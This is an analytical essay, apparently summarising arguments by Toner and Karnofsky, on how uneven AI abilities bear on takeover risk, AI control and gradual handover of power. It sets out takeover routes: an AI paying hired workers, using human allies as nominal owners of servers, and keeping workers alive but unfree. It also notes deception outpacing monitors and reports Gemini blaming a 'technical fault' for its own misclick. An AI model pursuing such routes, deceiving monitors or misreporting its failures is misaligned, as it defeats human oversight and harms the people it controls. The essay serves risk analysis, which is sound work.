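The argument that unevenness offers protection concerns takeover, which needs many abilities at once, but an AI could do serious harm with far fewer. An AI that could disable hospital computers but couldn't run a hospital would be dangerous, though nowhere near able to govern anyone. If it overestimated its own strength, it could also do great damage in a hopeless attempt at takeover.

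People might judge an AI by its weakest skills. In one example from Toner's talk, Google's Gemini took part in a public experiment in which models sold merchandise online. It reported that technical faults had made a publish button unresponsive, when it had failed to click in the right place. Someone who sees an AI make that mistake will find it hard to take it seriously as a security threat. But a model with uneven abilities can be bad at clicking buttons and good at breaking into computer systems, so a company might give a clumsy model access that it would never give a visibly brilliant one.

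The same mistake can distort decisions about timing. People who rely on one remaining weakness to keep them safe may postpone other precautions, even though weaknesses that held AI back have sometimes disappeared within months. Suppose a model can already break into computer systems, persuade people and coordinate, but loses track of its plans after a day. Better memory alone could make it a much more capable adversary.

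Whether a gap in an AI's abilities protects people therefore depends largely on what could make up for it. Weak persuasion skills offer little protection if the AI has money, because it could pay people to help instead. An inability to make long plans offers more protection, unless a person with bad intentions supplies the plan. In that case, the person may be the one who takes over, with unusually powerful help from the AI.

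### Which abilities come first

Toner argues that if unevenness persists, people should pay much more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. The order affects who gains power and who can still manage the situation, which affects how people develop AI next.

Defence is her most practical example. If AI improved evenly, people could wait for better models and then use them to protect computer networks, guard against biological threats and do safety research. If it improves unevenly, these tasks might be among the last things it does well. She therefore wants people to develop these abilities now, so that they end up among AI's more advanced ones.

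Computer security shows why skill alone may not be enough. A model that can find a flaw can help either the attacker or the owner of the network. But the attacker can use the flaw at once, while the owner has to write a repair, test it and install it on every machine, including those the owner has lost track of. The later steps depend on organisations, which adopt AI slowly. Small leads between developers prevent one company from gaining overwhelming power, but they also make this problem worse, because anyone with a downloaded model gains the same ability to attack a few months later.

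Toner also expects teams of people and AI to remain useful for a long time, with people covering the AI's weak points. She considers this a good sign for *AI control*, which uses AI systems to monitor and restrain other systems that may not be trustworthy. The order in which AI gains skills matters here too. If AI becomes good at spotting deception before it becomes good at deceiving, monitors will catch the early attempts. If it learns to deceive well first, people could run a large monitoring programme for years, apparently with success, and never learn what it had missed.

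Ems would not require separate forecasts for attackers, guards and repair crews, because all three would become available together. Each side's success would depend on how many ems it could afford to run.

### Electricity, chips and hired hands

*Self-sufficiency* is the ability of a population of AI systems to keep itself running and growing without human labour. It requires power stations, mines, chip factories, transport and a way to repair them. This is the hardest requirement for an uneven AI to meet, because a single job it can't do could eventually stop all the others.

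How long the copies could keep running depends on which trade is missing. Suppose nobody can make new chips and 10 percent of existing ones fail each year. Just under half would remain after seven years, and 300 million copies would take over 50 years to fall below a million. The copies would have a long time to learn how to make chips. If nobody can repair the power grid, the servers might stop within days or weeks. Robots doing these repairs would have to work in unfamiliar places and bad weather.

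Taking control doesn't require self-sufficiency, though. Human dictators have always needed farmers, engineers and soldiers, and they keep control by paying some, frightening others and making it hard for them to act together. AI could do the same. Most hired workers wouldn't need to know that an AI was involved, since an electrician who wires a server hall seldom asks who ultimately owns it. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent the servers and buy the property, so everything would officially belong to a person.

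Dependence on human workers would still limit what the AI could do. Workers could quit, report what they had seen, or ask for more as they realised how much the AI needed them. The AI would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but no particular reason to leave them free. If it killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply, it would soon destroy itself. An AI that plans well is therefore less likely to cause human extinction, but one with a gap in its understanding of power stations might not realise the mistake.

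Hired workers might also build the robots and factories that later replace them, because the work pays well. Ems would probably need hired labour too if they arrived before good robot bodies. They could stop relying on it sooner, because an em of an experienced electrician would know what a repair robot had to do and could notice when it was doing it badly.

### Handing over control without a fight

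People might make AI systems numerous and powerful of their own accord. Karnofsky thinks his scenario would most likely start this way because using AI is profitable, and he imagines AI systems taking part in companies' most important decisions long before any rebellion. The process could also continue without a rebellion.

Toner expects people to keep many positions of influence while relying more and more on AI for advice, and she wonders whether this would systematically change their decisions. For example, a minister could still sign the papers while an AI adviser drafts every option. If all ministers use copies of the same adviser, they may all overlook the same options, even if no copy seeks power or persuades anyone.

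By the definition used so far, a handover that people want is not a takeover, but it becomes much like one if they later change their minds and can't reverse it. In the family shop, the owners might let the manager keep the books, then deal with the suppliers, then choose the staff. Each decision saves them time, and the manager never locks them out. Years later they may still own the shop, but they couldn't dismiss the manager without closing it if no one in the family knows the suppliers or can read the accounts.

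An uneven AI would leave people with some of the work, which could slow a takeover. How much control they keep depends on what that work is. Someone who decides whom a shop hires has real influence, while someone who only carries the boxes a robot drops has very little. Reviewing the AI's work gives people less control if the review becomes a formality, as it may have for some changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied. People can take a task back only if some of them can still do it, so a firm that stops training juniors because AI does their work may be unable to reverse that choice once its older staff retire.
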